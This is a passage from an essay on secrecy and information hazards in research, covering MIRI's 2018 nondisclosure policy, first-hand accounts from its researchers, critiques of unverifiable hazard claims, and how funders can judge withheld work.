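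MIRI's strongest result, logical induction, got no outside review in that round. It is a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. MIRI hadn't yet written it up, and it asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential, so only two of the funder's own people reviewed it, after a presentation. MIRI put the paper online in September 2016, and in 2017 a leading machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave that review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, although it remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance. Confidentiality had delayed this favourable review, somewhat to MIRI's disadvantage.

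### MIRI's 2018 policy

In 2018 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI's main fear was that its work might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. The announcement gives two examples of how a theoretical advance can turn out. Interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each answer, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that do. MIRI thought it couldn't predict which kind of advance its own ideas would be, and that finding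 out might take years.

MIRI also wanted its researchers to think more freely. Some had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked. Researchers reported that their brainstorming went further at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues before worrying about its dangers.

MIRI's remaining reasons for withholding research had little to do with danger. It was in a hurry and thought it would progress faster if it spent less time explaining its work. It compared its current work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

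MIRI did not give fear of acausal threats as a reason for the policy. The policy is evidence about the drawbacks of withholding research, but it doesn't show that worries about extortion stopped research on decision theory. It also didn't end MIRI's publications on the subject, since Levinstein and Soares edited their paper for the journal a year later.

The announcement quotes Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, as saying that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and did something similar with timeless decision theory. She doesn't say what the danger was, but her remark suggests that the long wait for a full account of timeless decision theory was partly due to caution as well as slow writing.

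MIRI was frank about the costs of the new policy:

- It would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its ideas.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and outside scholars.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth supporting.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

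It expected these costs to be substantial. It planned to work on recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing other people down, but it expected to bear the rest "in full". It also called the lost collaboration with outsiders working on the same problems a real cost.

Privacy plausibly helps researchers think more freely. Bostrom gives the similar example of the Federal Reserve, where publishing transcripts seemed to make discussion worse. But the evidence from MIRI is what its researchers said about their own retreats, and nobody compared the quality of the ideas. Even if privacy helps people have ideas, someone still has to find flaws like those in MIRI's papers afterwards. A group can brainstorm in private and still publish its conclusions, but MIRI's policy was to withhold its conclusions by default too.

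### How much of the loss comes from secrecy

Outside criticism of MIRI's work was scarce even when anyone could read it. Two years after the paper on functional decision theory appeared, MacAskill could point to only one public discussion of it by an academic decision theorist. He wrote his own because someone suggested it, and warned that he probably wouldn't have time to answer comments. Open Philanthropy had to commission its reviews, and found it especially hard to find people qualified to judge the paper on self-reasoning programs. That paper's one outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project.

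MIRI's own explanation, which Soares gave in a footnote to the 2018 announcement, was that no venue in AI seemed to want papers whose message is that their writers used to be confused about something and are now a little less so. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated. He apologised for having written papers that explained the original confusion poorly. When the 2016 reviews came out, MIRI (2016) had also suggested that its exposition might be weak, or that the importance of the results was hard to judge from the papers alone. The lack of a venue is only a partial explanation for decision theory, since philosophy journals do publish it, but their referees wanted clearer definitions and more attention to earlier work than Yudkowsky and Soares had provided.

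Poor outside engagement was also one reason for the secrecy, which then made engagement even harder. MIRI said that withholding would have felt like a much greater loss if other people had been interested in the same confusions. Instead, Soares kept meeting readers who had deeply misunderstood the papers, and he concluded that people weren't getting much out of them.

Secrecy prevents more criticism when more people would otherwise have read the work. Suppose three colleagues check a paper and each has a 20% chance of noticing a particular mistake. If their chances are independent, someone notices it 49% of the time. Adding two outside readers would raise that to 67%, and adding twenty would raise it to 99%. If only two outsiders would have read the paper closely, secrecy lowers the chance of catching the mistake by 18 percentage points, much less than in a busy field. But colleagues share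 assumptions and tend to miss the same things, so the calculation probably underestimates how much outsiders would help. The authors missed the error in the 2016 proof, and one paid reviewer found it.

Neglect is also easier to fix than secrecy. A funder can pay for reviews of a public paper that everyone has ignored, as Open Philanthropy did, and a critic can criticize it years later, as MacAskill did. Neither can happen to a withheld paper unless its authors consent.

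Nobody has measured these effects in decision theory, but the economist Daniel Gross has measured some effects of secrecy on inventors. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications. The orders halted examination and barred inventors from disclosing their inventions or filing abroad, and officials lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross compared inventions and areas of technology that the orders affected with others they affected less or not at all. Inventors moved their patenting away from the affected areas, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also held back commercial use and follow-on inventions, though it seems to have kept the technology out of public view.

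The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because officials chose which inventions to keep secret based on their military importance, in fields such as radar that might have developed differently after the war anyway. The inventors were also ordered to keep their work secret, whereas MIRI chose its policy and its researchers could keep building on each other's results. Gross measured lost follow-on work, not uncorrected mistakes. He gives good reason to think that secrecy can slow a field for years after it is lifted, but his figures can't be applied to a small theoretical subject with few readers.

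MIRI's secrecy may do more lasting damage than the wartime orders in one respect. The wartime inventors had already written up their inventions, so other people could use them once the orders were lifted, but MIRI's researchers were also writing less. In the 2018 announcement, Soares said that he had solved the original version of one of the main problems on MIRI's research agenda, and that a paper describing the solution would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually."

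## How restricted access closes a research community

A group that stops publishing its ideas still has to decide who may hear them. Usually one researcher suspects that an idea is dangerous and tells only a few colleagues she trusts, who agree not to pass it on. After that, anyone else who wants to learn the idea needs a member of the group to vouch for them.

Access to restricted ideas can become a mark of status even if nobody in the group wants prestige. Members share these ideas with people whose judgement they respect, so knowing them becomes a sign of good judgement. A newcomer can't gain entry by studying the group's work, because it isn't public. She also can't find out what the group already knows, so she may spend months on a problem it solved or abandoned years ago.

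Restricted access also makes disagreement harder. If a newcomer doubts a conclusion that depends on the hidden idea, a member can reply that she would agree if she knew what they know. *Security Classification of Information*, a work on government secrecy, describes officials using this argument on citizens and Congress, who then have to accept the officials' decision. The member may be right, but the newcomer can't check. She can defer or reserve judgement, and the group will probably trust her more easily if she defers.

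Deference also makes agreement look like better evidence than it is. Suppose five insiders each have a 70% chance of judging some question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and all five agree only 17% of the time. If four defer to the fifth, the group is right 70% of the time and always unanimous. A newcomer who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability will trust the second group more, although it is wrong nearly twice as often.

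### Kantrowitz and his critics

*The Weapon of Openness* (1989), by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, makes the best-known argument that secrets give insiders status. Its subject is military technology in peacetime. Academic scientists gain recognition by publishing, so they can succeed without pleasing a boss. When they can't publish, Kantrowitz argued, their rewards depend on "finding favor with superiors", and "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". He thought that access was the main source of power for many insiders, which gave them a personal reason to see publication as dangerous. He admitted that researchers, himself included, are biased in favour of openness.

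Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for the sake of prestige, politics or money. In open science, opponents argue over a cherished error in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project the argument becomes a political fight that the stronger side wins. Secrecy also hurts new ideas, because an inventor usually has to win support outside a hierarchy before anyone inside will listen.

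He thought the damage grew with time. In his view, the scientific organisations that the United States created at the start of the Second World War used secrecy well because their recruits still had the habits of open science. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old, well-developed secrecy system.

A sympathetic reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Kantrowitz offered few examples and cited almost no sources, and that private companies develop products in secret without obviously decaying. A more sceptical commenter replied that secret agencies have lasted for decades and don't seem to have become dramatically worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. The US National Security Agency probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.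 Nuclear physicists' early decision to limit what they published may have given the Manhattan Project its lead over rival programmes.

Participants also disagreed about how much the NSA example proves. One claimed that the agency was about 30 years ahead of public cryptography. Another offered to bet against this at 15 to 1 and said that differential cryptanalysis had come from IBM.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the harms of secrecy grow over time. If they do, even a successful secret institution should eventually open up or close down. If they stay roughly constant, it can remain secret for as long as the benefits are larger. The Manhattan Project fits either view because it lasted only a few years, but the NSA's record is harder for Kantrowitz to explain.

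These successes do little to answer his point about status, since an agency can break codes and still be full of people competing for clearances. Code-breakers can also test a method on a cipher, and even a senior colleague will find it hard to explain away a failure. Decision theorists have no such test, so an error they are attached to is likely to last longer.

### Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to logical induction, wrote the most detailed first-hand account of secrecy there, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops for much the same community.

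Taylor writes that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, after its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many researchers worked on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She remembers a rule against even asking colleagues what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. Ten researchers form 45 possible pairs, so the executive would have to understand all ten projects well enough to notice which pairs should talk.

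A follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), deals directly with decision theory. Taylor says MIRI's leaders were considering mathematical models of agents that bind themselves in advance and extort one another, generalising the game of chicken. She says the details were secret because of harms that people mostly didn't specify. MIRI's 2018 announcement didn't mention extortion, so her account is rare evidence that fear of extortion restricted research.

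Taylor also describes pressure to defer. People at MIRI discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, saying that open discussion would speed its arrival. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted that advanced AI was coming soon, she must think herself a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. She adds that Yudkowsky would strongly reject that way of arguing.

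In another conversation, Nate Soares, then her boss, suggested that the pieces needed to build human-level AI might already exist. He wouldn't explain how to combine them but encouraged her to work it out. She came to believe that she had to pretend to have such knowledge to be admitted to "an inner ring". Soares later said he hadn't meant to call the idea likely and hadn't expected either of them to produce a workable design. Even if she misread him, secrecy made the misreading harder to correct, because she had only a hint to interpret.

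In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had been afraid that a MIRI executive might kill her, although she would have bet heavily against it, and had thought about how different decision theories respond to a threat with a gun. She thinks that her illness had many causes, and that the disturbing ideas did harm mainly because she couldn't talk about them most of the time.

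Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and a prominent blogger in the community, disputed this explanation. He blamed an informal circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI. He said the circle encouraged people to distrust MIRI and CFAR and to take psychedelic drugs, but that he lacked hard evidence for some points. Vassar disagreed. After the two talked, Alexander added that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred in one part of the social network around 2017, and that Vassar might not have been central to it.

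Taylor replied that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and that his criticism of MIRI had helped her. She wrote that at least two other former MIRI employees had become psychotic without much contact with him. It is impossible to tell from these accounts how much secrecy contributed to any one person's illness. Drugs, lost sleep, frightening subject matter and socializing almost entirely with colleagues are all plausible causes.

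LessWrong's readers mostly sided with Alexander. By Taylor's count, her first post's score fell from above 200 to 61 after his comment appeared, while the comment reached 382. Readers may have thought he had supplied important missing facts, or some may have deferred to him as a psychiatrist they already admired.

Other people partly support Taylor's evidence about the secrecy rule, and the argument about her illness doesn't affect it. Soares wrote that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misconstrued some of his statements and they had regularly misunderstood each other. He recalled that the researchers themselves had wanted closed projects. They then argued at length about whether even the list of participants should be private, until he told them to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor remembers a rule set by her superiors. She complained about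 it, and MIRI may have changed it. In both accounts, researchers ended up going through an executive.

Some commenters defended the rule by pointing out that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what they need to know, because even trustworthy people sometimes slip. They added that it may be too late to introduce a policy once a group knows it has a dangerous secret. Taylor answered that this rule concealed only who was working on a secret project, and that a researcher could have admitted to having one without saying which. That seems right. The rule protected very little information, and it stopped researchers from finding out which colleagues could help them.

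*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that a single organisation could reconcile collaboration with secrecy by being "open on the inside, closed to the outside". This is one of the better arguments for a closed institute, but according to the post, MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this respect.

MIRI looked for newcomers. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes working on undisclosed research, handling admissions to workshops on AI risk, and doing most of the technical interviews for engineers. He also ran a programme that gave people grants to study machine learning for three months. Outsiders could get in, but a few insiders screened them first, as at most small employers.

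Taylor gives one example of people using the hazard label well outside research. In 2018 or 2019, an acquaintance who didn't work at MIRI made her promise secrecy before describing how someone in the wider community had died, because the story supposedly contained an infohazard. Taylor came to think that the label had mainly discouraged people from asking what had happened, although there are good reasons to be discreet about a death, such as concern for the family or for vulnerable readers.

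### When the hazard is more concrete

The danger of sharing information is much better established in biosecurity than in decision theory, because instructions for making a pathogen could help someone kill a great many people. A member of the biosecurity community within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, says that even senior people there disagree about what counts as hazardous. Junior people therefore can't easily learn what they may discuss, and a senior person who explains why something is too dangerous to share may spread the dangerous information further.

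The same account describes juniors deferring to conclusions without having heard the reasons for them. One researcher complained that newcomers focus on a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and neglect other defences. A professor sympathetic to the movement couldn't understand how its members expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature.

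Stockpiling high-grade powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, before storage. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost around $8 billion a year. Whether this is worth it depends on how likely the worst pandemics are and what they would be like, and people avoid discussing those details.

This evidence consists of one insider's observations and some comments from colleagues, most of them anonymous. It doesn't show how many juniors defer, or whether they would defer less if everyone spoke freely. The insider also blames a single funder whose overstretched staff effectively controlled entry to the field. A grantmaker at another organisation agreed that there was a problem but thought hazards were only one cause. The grantmaker's own organisation also held back because writing takes time and because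 it worried about its public image and donor relations. The grantmaker thought these obstacles were easier to remove.

The account's author contrasted biosecurity, where secrecy was stricter, with AI alignment, which seemed to have a thriving public discussion online.

### Insularity without secrets

AI safety can still look closed to outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, often live with and date one another, and depend heavily on donors connected to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

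Some of the barriers come from ordinary favouritism. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. To join the Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, people have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

Distrust of academia contributes too. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. None of these reasons had to do with an idea being dangerous. Slow publication also contributes, since even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper.

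A field can become insular without anyone declaring an idea hazardous. Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network, is public. Yet Transformer reports that academics who study language models are frustrated with newcomers who ignore their conferences and reinvent existing methods. So where researchers do withhold ideas for safety, some of their field's insularity would probably exist anyway.

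AI companies also restrict publication for commercial reasons. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. He said the reviews affected which projects people were willing to start. Fear of information hazards could discourage researchers in the same way, but the caution of a company's lawyers should not be attributed to that fear.

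### What is different about decision theory

Decision theory for AI has most of these features, including a small group of specialists and a literature that is largely on forums. It also sounds strange to outsiders. Krueger says that some claims on LessWrong make established academics dismiss its users. One is that "AIs might make decisions based on what other imagined AIs might do", which roughly describes acausal reasoning. Academics who stay away for this reason aren't responding to secrecy, since the claim is public.

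In biosecurity, a newcomer can gain access by showing that she is careful and has good motives. This doesn't work for acausal extortion, because the supposed danger is that learning about it makes a person a target, however trustworthy she is. Refusing to tell her then looks like kindness. She could accept the risk, but she would have to do so without knowing what it was.

Academic philosophers work on many of the same problems in the open. They resemble what Kantrowitz called an uncoupled open programme, which is cheap public research by people with no access to the secret work. His example was cryptography, where a former NSA director had objected that a handful of outside mathematicians might reveal weaknesses in other countries' codes. Kantrowitz inferred that a small open group could find things that a large secret one would miss. Schwarz and MacAskill similarly criticised functional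 decision theory without needing anyone at MIRI to give them access, though they were working from a published paper.

A philosophy student can learn the state of the debate from journals and books, and can disagree with its leading figures in print. But academic philosophy also has barriers, including scarce jobs and referees who expect authors to know the existing literature. Opinions also cluster in the field. Decision theorists are much more likely than other philosophers to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nobody attributes this to secret knowledge. They may understand the problem better, or they may have learned it from similar teachers.

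Agreement around MIRI is equally hard to interpret. Before she joined, Taylor had already concluded that taking one box was more rational, and the community attracted her partly because its members cared about such questions. If people join because they already agree, a group can be nearly unanimous without anyone deferring to the others.

Decision theory as a field also stayed more open than MIRI. In 2019, while MIRI's nondisclosure policy was in force, Kokotajlo published his argument about commitment races, a topic close to the mathematics that Taylor says MIRI kept secret. Yudkowsky and Dai debated it with him in the public comments, where anyone could reply. But a newcomer to the problem had no way to find out whether MIRI had already solved part of it.

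## Why a withheld idea can keep a reputation it has not earned

A researcher who says she has an idea too dangerous to share claims credit for having an important idea and for being responsible enough to keep it to herself. Her listeners can't check whether she deserves either. If the idea is wrong, or someone else published it years ago, they will probably never find out, and she may not either.

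People may also think more highly of information because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments about American foreign policy. Participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations, judged government documents to be better when they were secret, and thought better of other people's decisions when those were based on secret information. The researchers wrote in The New York Times (*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*) that the information was otherwise identical. But governments have procedures for deciding what to classify, so a secret label might reasonably suggest some quality. A researcher who declares her own idea hazardous often follows no such procedure.

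### Millidge's argument

In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in detail that people claim far too often that an idea is hazardous, because such claims bring status and overclaiming carries no penalty. He had come into AI safety convinced that dangerous ideas should stay secret, and changed his mind after seeing the practice up close. He still thinks that someone who finds a way to train AI systems 100 times faster should generally keep quiet about it. He compares the overclaiming to a market where nobody can bet against an overpriced asset. A critic who suspects that a hidden idea is worthless can't examine it to find its flaws.

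Millidge also thinks the label discourages people from checking their own ideas. Searching the literature is tedious, and someone who has decided not to pursue an idea has little reason to search. Several times, people told him they had a very hazardous idea, and when he eventually heard it, he recognised something that had been public for years, with mixed evidence that it worked. People who never discover this come to think dangerous ideas are easy to find, which makes the next claim to have found one sound more plausible.

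Whether an idea looks new seems to depend on how hard anyone searches for earlier versions of it. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts were asked to look specifically for earlier sources of 50 research proposals written by language models. They found that 24% either paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, without acknowledgement. That figure can't be applied to human researchers, but it shows how much a determined search can find.

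Even a new idea may not work, and experts are poor at predicting whether it will. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas for language-model research, some from people and some from an AI model that is now long out of date, spending about 100 hours on each. Experts had scored the ideas on paper, and reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The two sets of scores were mostly weakly correlated. Average scores fell from 4.6 to 4.0 out of 10 for the human ideas and from 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI ideas. A few trusted colleagues who agree that a secret idea sounds powerful are in the same position as the experts who scored the ideas on paper.

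### From machine learning to decision theory

Millidge's evidence is personal observation, and he doesn't say how many hazard claims he heard or what share were stale. His sample may also be skewed toward weak ideas, because people are more willing to reveal an idea once they no longer think it's dangerous.

His point about rediscovery also relies on machine learning being crowded. Thousands of people have tried the simple ideas, mostly without publishing their failures, so an idea that seems missing from the literature has often already failed for several doctoral students. Far fewer people work on decision theory, so a new idea there is less likely to be a repeat. Repeats still happen, though. When Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory, he noticed two similar proposals that it didn't cite.

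The lack of feedback is worse in decision theory. Someone with an idea for faster training can run it and see whether it works. Decision theorists have to rely on argument, and an idea known only to a small group gets very little of it.

Millidge would accept a hazard claim only if there were strong evidence that the idea works on real AI systems at scale, is a substantial advance, isn't already known, and has no particular use for safety. A purely theoretical idea about threats could hardly meet the first condition, so the test would rule out nearly every hazard claim in decision theory, including any correct ones. One alignment researcher objected that the first condition is too strict even in AI, because an idea can be like an early part of a rocket, which does nothing impressive until someone has built the other parts.

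Timeless decision theory had a reputation before Yudkowsky wrote it up. One LessWrong user later admitted assuming that Yudkowsky had a fully worked-out account of how an agent should reason about the output of its own computation. His write-up, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, was by his own description a list of starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could recreate the theory. He was responding to Dai, who had complained that people could have saved a lot of time guessing if Yudkowsky had explained earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, roughly uncertainty about the results of calculations one hasn't done. In 2017, the paper on functional decision theory still listed as an open problem a central part of what the user had assumed was worked out.

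In *What's the difference between an real artist and a poseur?*, a critic called Yudkowsky's unwritten ideas "vaporware", software that a company advertises but never releases. The reply was that Dai and some others had understood the theory from what was already public. That is a fair answer, since Dai had developed a closely related theory. The theory had earned some of its reputation, but at least one reader had credited it with a solution that didn't exist. Slow writing may explain why the ideas stayed unwritten as well as caution does, and it had the same effect on readers.

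### What an announcement is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how a listener can judge how much to believe someone who announces a hazard. Suppose that researchers have 1,000 candidate ideas, of which 2% are true, new and dangerous. They announce a hazard for 90% of these ideas. They also announce one for 30% of the rest, because they are mistaken or enjoy the status.

| | Real ideas | Duds | Share that are real |
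|---|---|---|---|
| All candidate ideas | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Announced as hazards | 18 | 294 | 6% |
| Announced, and passed one check | 18 | 59 | 23% |
| Announced, and passed two independent checks | 18 | 12 | 60% |

Someone with a real idea is three times as likely to make the announcement as someone with a dud, so hearing it triples the odds that the idea is real, from 1:49 to 3:49. The probability is still only about 6%. A listener who considers only how someone with a real hazard would behave will be far too confident that the idea is real, because duds are much more common to begin with.

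The check in the table passes every real idea and catches 80% of the duds. It could be a literature search, or an hour with a sceptical colleague who knows the field. Passing it multiplies the odds that an idea is real by five, more than the announcement did. A second check helps as much again only if it catches different mistakes.

The status gained by announcing a withheld idea makes the announcement less informative, because it gives people whose ideas don't work a reason to announce them too. If they do so 60% of the time, the probability that an announced idea works drops to 3%. If they do so 90% of the time, as often as people whose ideas work, the announcement carries no information.

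Even a 6% chance of severe harm may be a good reason not to press a researcher to publish, but it is a poor reason to fund or defer to her.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If 20% of candidate ideas were real, an announcement would raise the probability to 43%. Millidge would presumably start low, since he thinks science advances through many people building on one another's work and a lone insight is rarely decisive. In *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, critics offered Claude Shannon as a counterexample, arguing that he had worked out the core of information theory almost alone in the 1940s and surprised nearly everyone. Others pointed to an earlier paper by Ralph Hartley and thought engineers would soon have found the practical results without Shannon.

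One participant contrasted Shannon's information theory with the transistor. Several laboratories knew about the problem the transistor solved and were working on it, so its inventors feared that someone would beat them to it. Most engineers hadn't noticed the problem that information theory addressed. A secret is worth more when few people have noticed the problem. Commitment races are more like the transistor, because the problem is public and several capable people have worked on it. Somebody could still have an idea about threats that no one else has thought to look for, but a listener can't tell that from the announcement.

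### How honest claims lose credit

Unreliable claims also hurt people whose claims are true, for the same reason that good used cars are hard to sell in Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and the other half are lemons worth $2,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $6,000, so an owner who values her good car at $8,000 keeps it. Once the good cars are gone, buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $2,000.

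The same can happen with withheld ideas. Suppose a real idea deserves 100 units of credit, a dud deserves none, and 18 of 312 announced ideas are real. Listeners who can't tell which are real give each about 6 units. A person with a dud gains 6 undeserved units, while a person with a real idea loses 94 by not publishing it. If half of the people with real ideas stop announcing them, only 9 of the remaining 303 announced ideas are real, and listeners who notice will cut the credit to about 3. People with duds have no reason to stop, because announcing an idea takes little effort.

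If people with real ideas stop announcing that they have them, they might say nothing, which deprives others of a warning, or they might publish the ideas and spread the danger. Fewer people listen to those who keep giving honest warnings.

Akerlof discusses guarantees and brand names among the institutions that counteract this problem. A guarantee works partly because a seller who knows her car is a lemon won't want to offer one. But Millidge thinks most people who overclaim are sincere, and a sincere researcher would gladly guarantee her idea. She would still lose something if the idea failed, but only if somebody eventually saw it, so the guarantee has no force if she withholds the idea forever. A good record could serve as a brand name, though outsiders can judge the record of an organization like MIRI only by what it has released.

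### Untestable, untested and privately tested claims

Only some of the hazard claims that critics often call unfalsifiable actually are. Others haven't been tested, and some have passed a test that outsiders can't see.

Yudkowsky's fear that "some unknown variant" of Roko's basilisk might be dangerous can't be tested, because however many variants people refute, there might be another. The fear may still be reasonable, but the lack of a refutation is no evidence for it. Critch's opposing belief, stated in *Acausal normalcy*, is that no powerful information hazards about acausal trade survive clear reasoning. One good example would refute this, but anyone who had one would have a reason not to publish it, so the absence of public refutations supports Critch's belief less than it would in an ordinary dispute.

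By contrast, researchers could test, without publishing a paper, whether training on it makes a language model better at extortion. If nobody has done so, the claim that it does deserves no more credit than any other guess, and calling the claim unfalsifiable wrongly excuses its author from testing it.

Social pressure can keep claims untested. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum argued publicly for treating a potential information hazard more casually, a commenter suggested taking the post down unless the author had first talked privately to people who were more worried. The author had already done so and heard nothing convincing. The commenter was reasonably concerned that worried people can't fully answer a public argument without discussing what they want to keep quiet. But if critics must argue in private too, outsiders learn only that a hazard is supposed to exist.

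Cryptography has some good examples of private tests. In March 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that Google had found a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. The method would need about 20 times fewer physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, than earlier estimates. Google withheld the quantum circuits, which list the operations the machine would perform, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for convincing people that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

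A public program ran the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the qubits and operations. Google's proof showed that the program had run and produced those counts. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a better result. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how bugs in the program let a fake circuit pass as having none of the most resource-intensive operations when it had about 6 million. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood.

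Gidney (2026) describes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* how the secret ended. Gidney had found the improvement and agreed to withhold it after others questioned whether publishing was wise. About two months after the announcement, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits with similar resource requirements, having worked out the key ideas from the team's earlier papers. The withheld result was genuine and deserved its reputation, but it was less hidden than it seemed, as Gidney had expected.

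Decision theorists would struggle to copy this method. The statement being proved has to be public, and in decision theory that statement is often the supposed hazard. The check also has to be mechanical, and a computer could verify a theorem about what certain agents will do, but it could not verify that real people or AI systems are enough like those agents to be in danger.

Outsiders can know even less and still have good reason to believe a claim. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and published no methods. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed two days earlier that the discovery was new and valid. Anthropic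 and OpenAI are hurrying to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, years ahead of their earlier plans. That work is expensive, so they are unlikely to be bluffing. A few colleagues who vouch for a secret idea about acausal threats usually have no comparable test to run, and they lose little if they are wrong.

### Researchers who say nothing

Millidge's argument applies to people who announce that they have a secret. A careful researcher may tell nobody, in which case she gains no status from the idea and can't be overrated for it. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how little uranium-235 a bomb would need. They didn't publish the result or hint at it in public, but sent it to the British government, which could have other physicists check it. If others will eventually publish an idea anyway, the researcher who objected to Millidge's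 conditions recommends telling nobody and working on something else, since little is lost if the idea is wrong.

Complete silence is hard to keep up for long. Someone who spends two years on a secret project has to tell her employer or funders something, and even "I can't discuss it" is a hazard announcement. An institute that depends on donations can hardly avoid making such an announcement.

Refusing all credit for withheld work would also reward recklessness. Suppose two researchers independently find the same dangerous result. One publishes it and gets a job, while the other keeps it to herself and appears to have done nothing. If employers always choose on this basis, the field will fill up with people who publish whatever they find, and careful researchers will learn to do the same. This is a strong reason to give withheld work some credit, but not to take every claim at face value.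 In the earlier example, one decent check raises the credit an honest claim deserves from 6 units to 23, so people with real ideas have the most to gain from allowing one. Some will still refuse because they believe hearing the idea would endanger whoever checked it, and outsiders can't distinguish them from people making false claims.

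## Judging research that no outsider can read

A funder who can't read a group's research still has to decide whether to pay for it. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who compared AI safety organisations each year to help donors choose, described the difficulty in December 2018, a month after MIRI announced it would keep most results internal. If donors support everyone who tells them "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret", charlatans will take advantage of them, but if they refuse, they give researchers a financial reason to publish things that may be dangerous.

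Larks normally compared what an organisation had produced with what it had spent. MIRI had published almost nothing in 2018 and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, so this comparison was not useful. Larks accepted that the research might need to be secret, but could think of less flattering explanations. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable, its researchers might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad. Larks also worried that a field that hides its best work looks unproductive and puts off newcomers.

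One of MIRI's supporters found it funny that Larks complained both that MIRI might have no good research and that it was hiding good research. The complaints can't both be true of the same project, but a donor who can't read the work has to consider both possibilities.

Funding a fixed share of secret projects doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful group has a dangerous result and would be certain of a $1 million grant if it published. It would give up as much as $400,000 to avoid the harm, so it will stay silent if it would still have at least a 60% chance of the grant. A charlatan must spend $50,000 on a convincing application, so applying is profitable on average whenever the chance is above 5%. Any funding rate high enough to keep the careful group silent therefore also attracts the charlatan.

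The funder therefore needs a way to tell careful groups from charlatans, though it can be far from perfect. A check that approves at least 60% of careful groups and at most 5% of charlatans would be enough. A sincere group that has fooled itself is harder to deter, because it doesn't know it is wasting money and will apply however low its chance of approval.

### Track records, trusted readers and briefings

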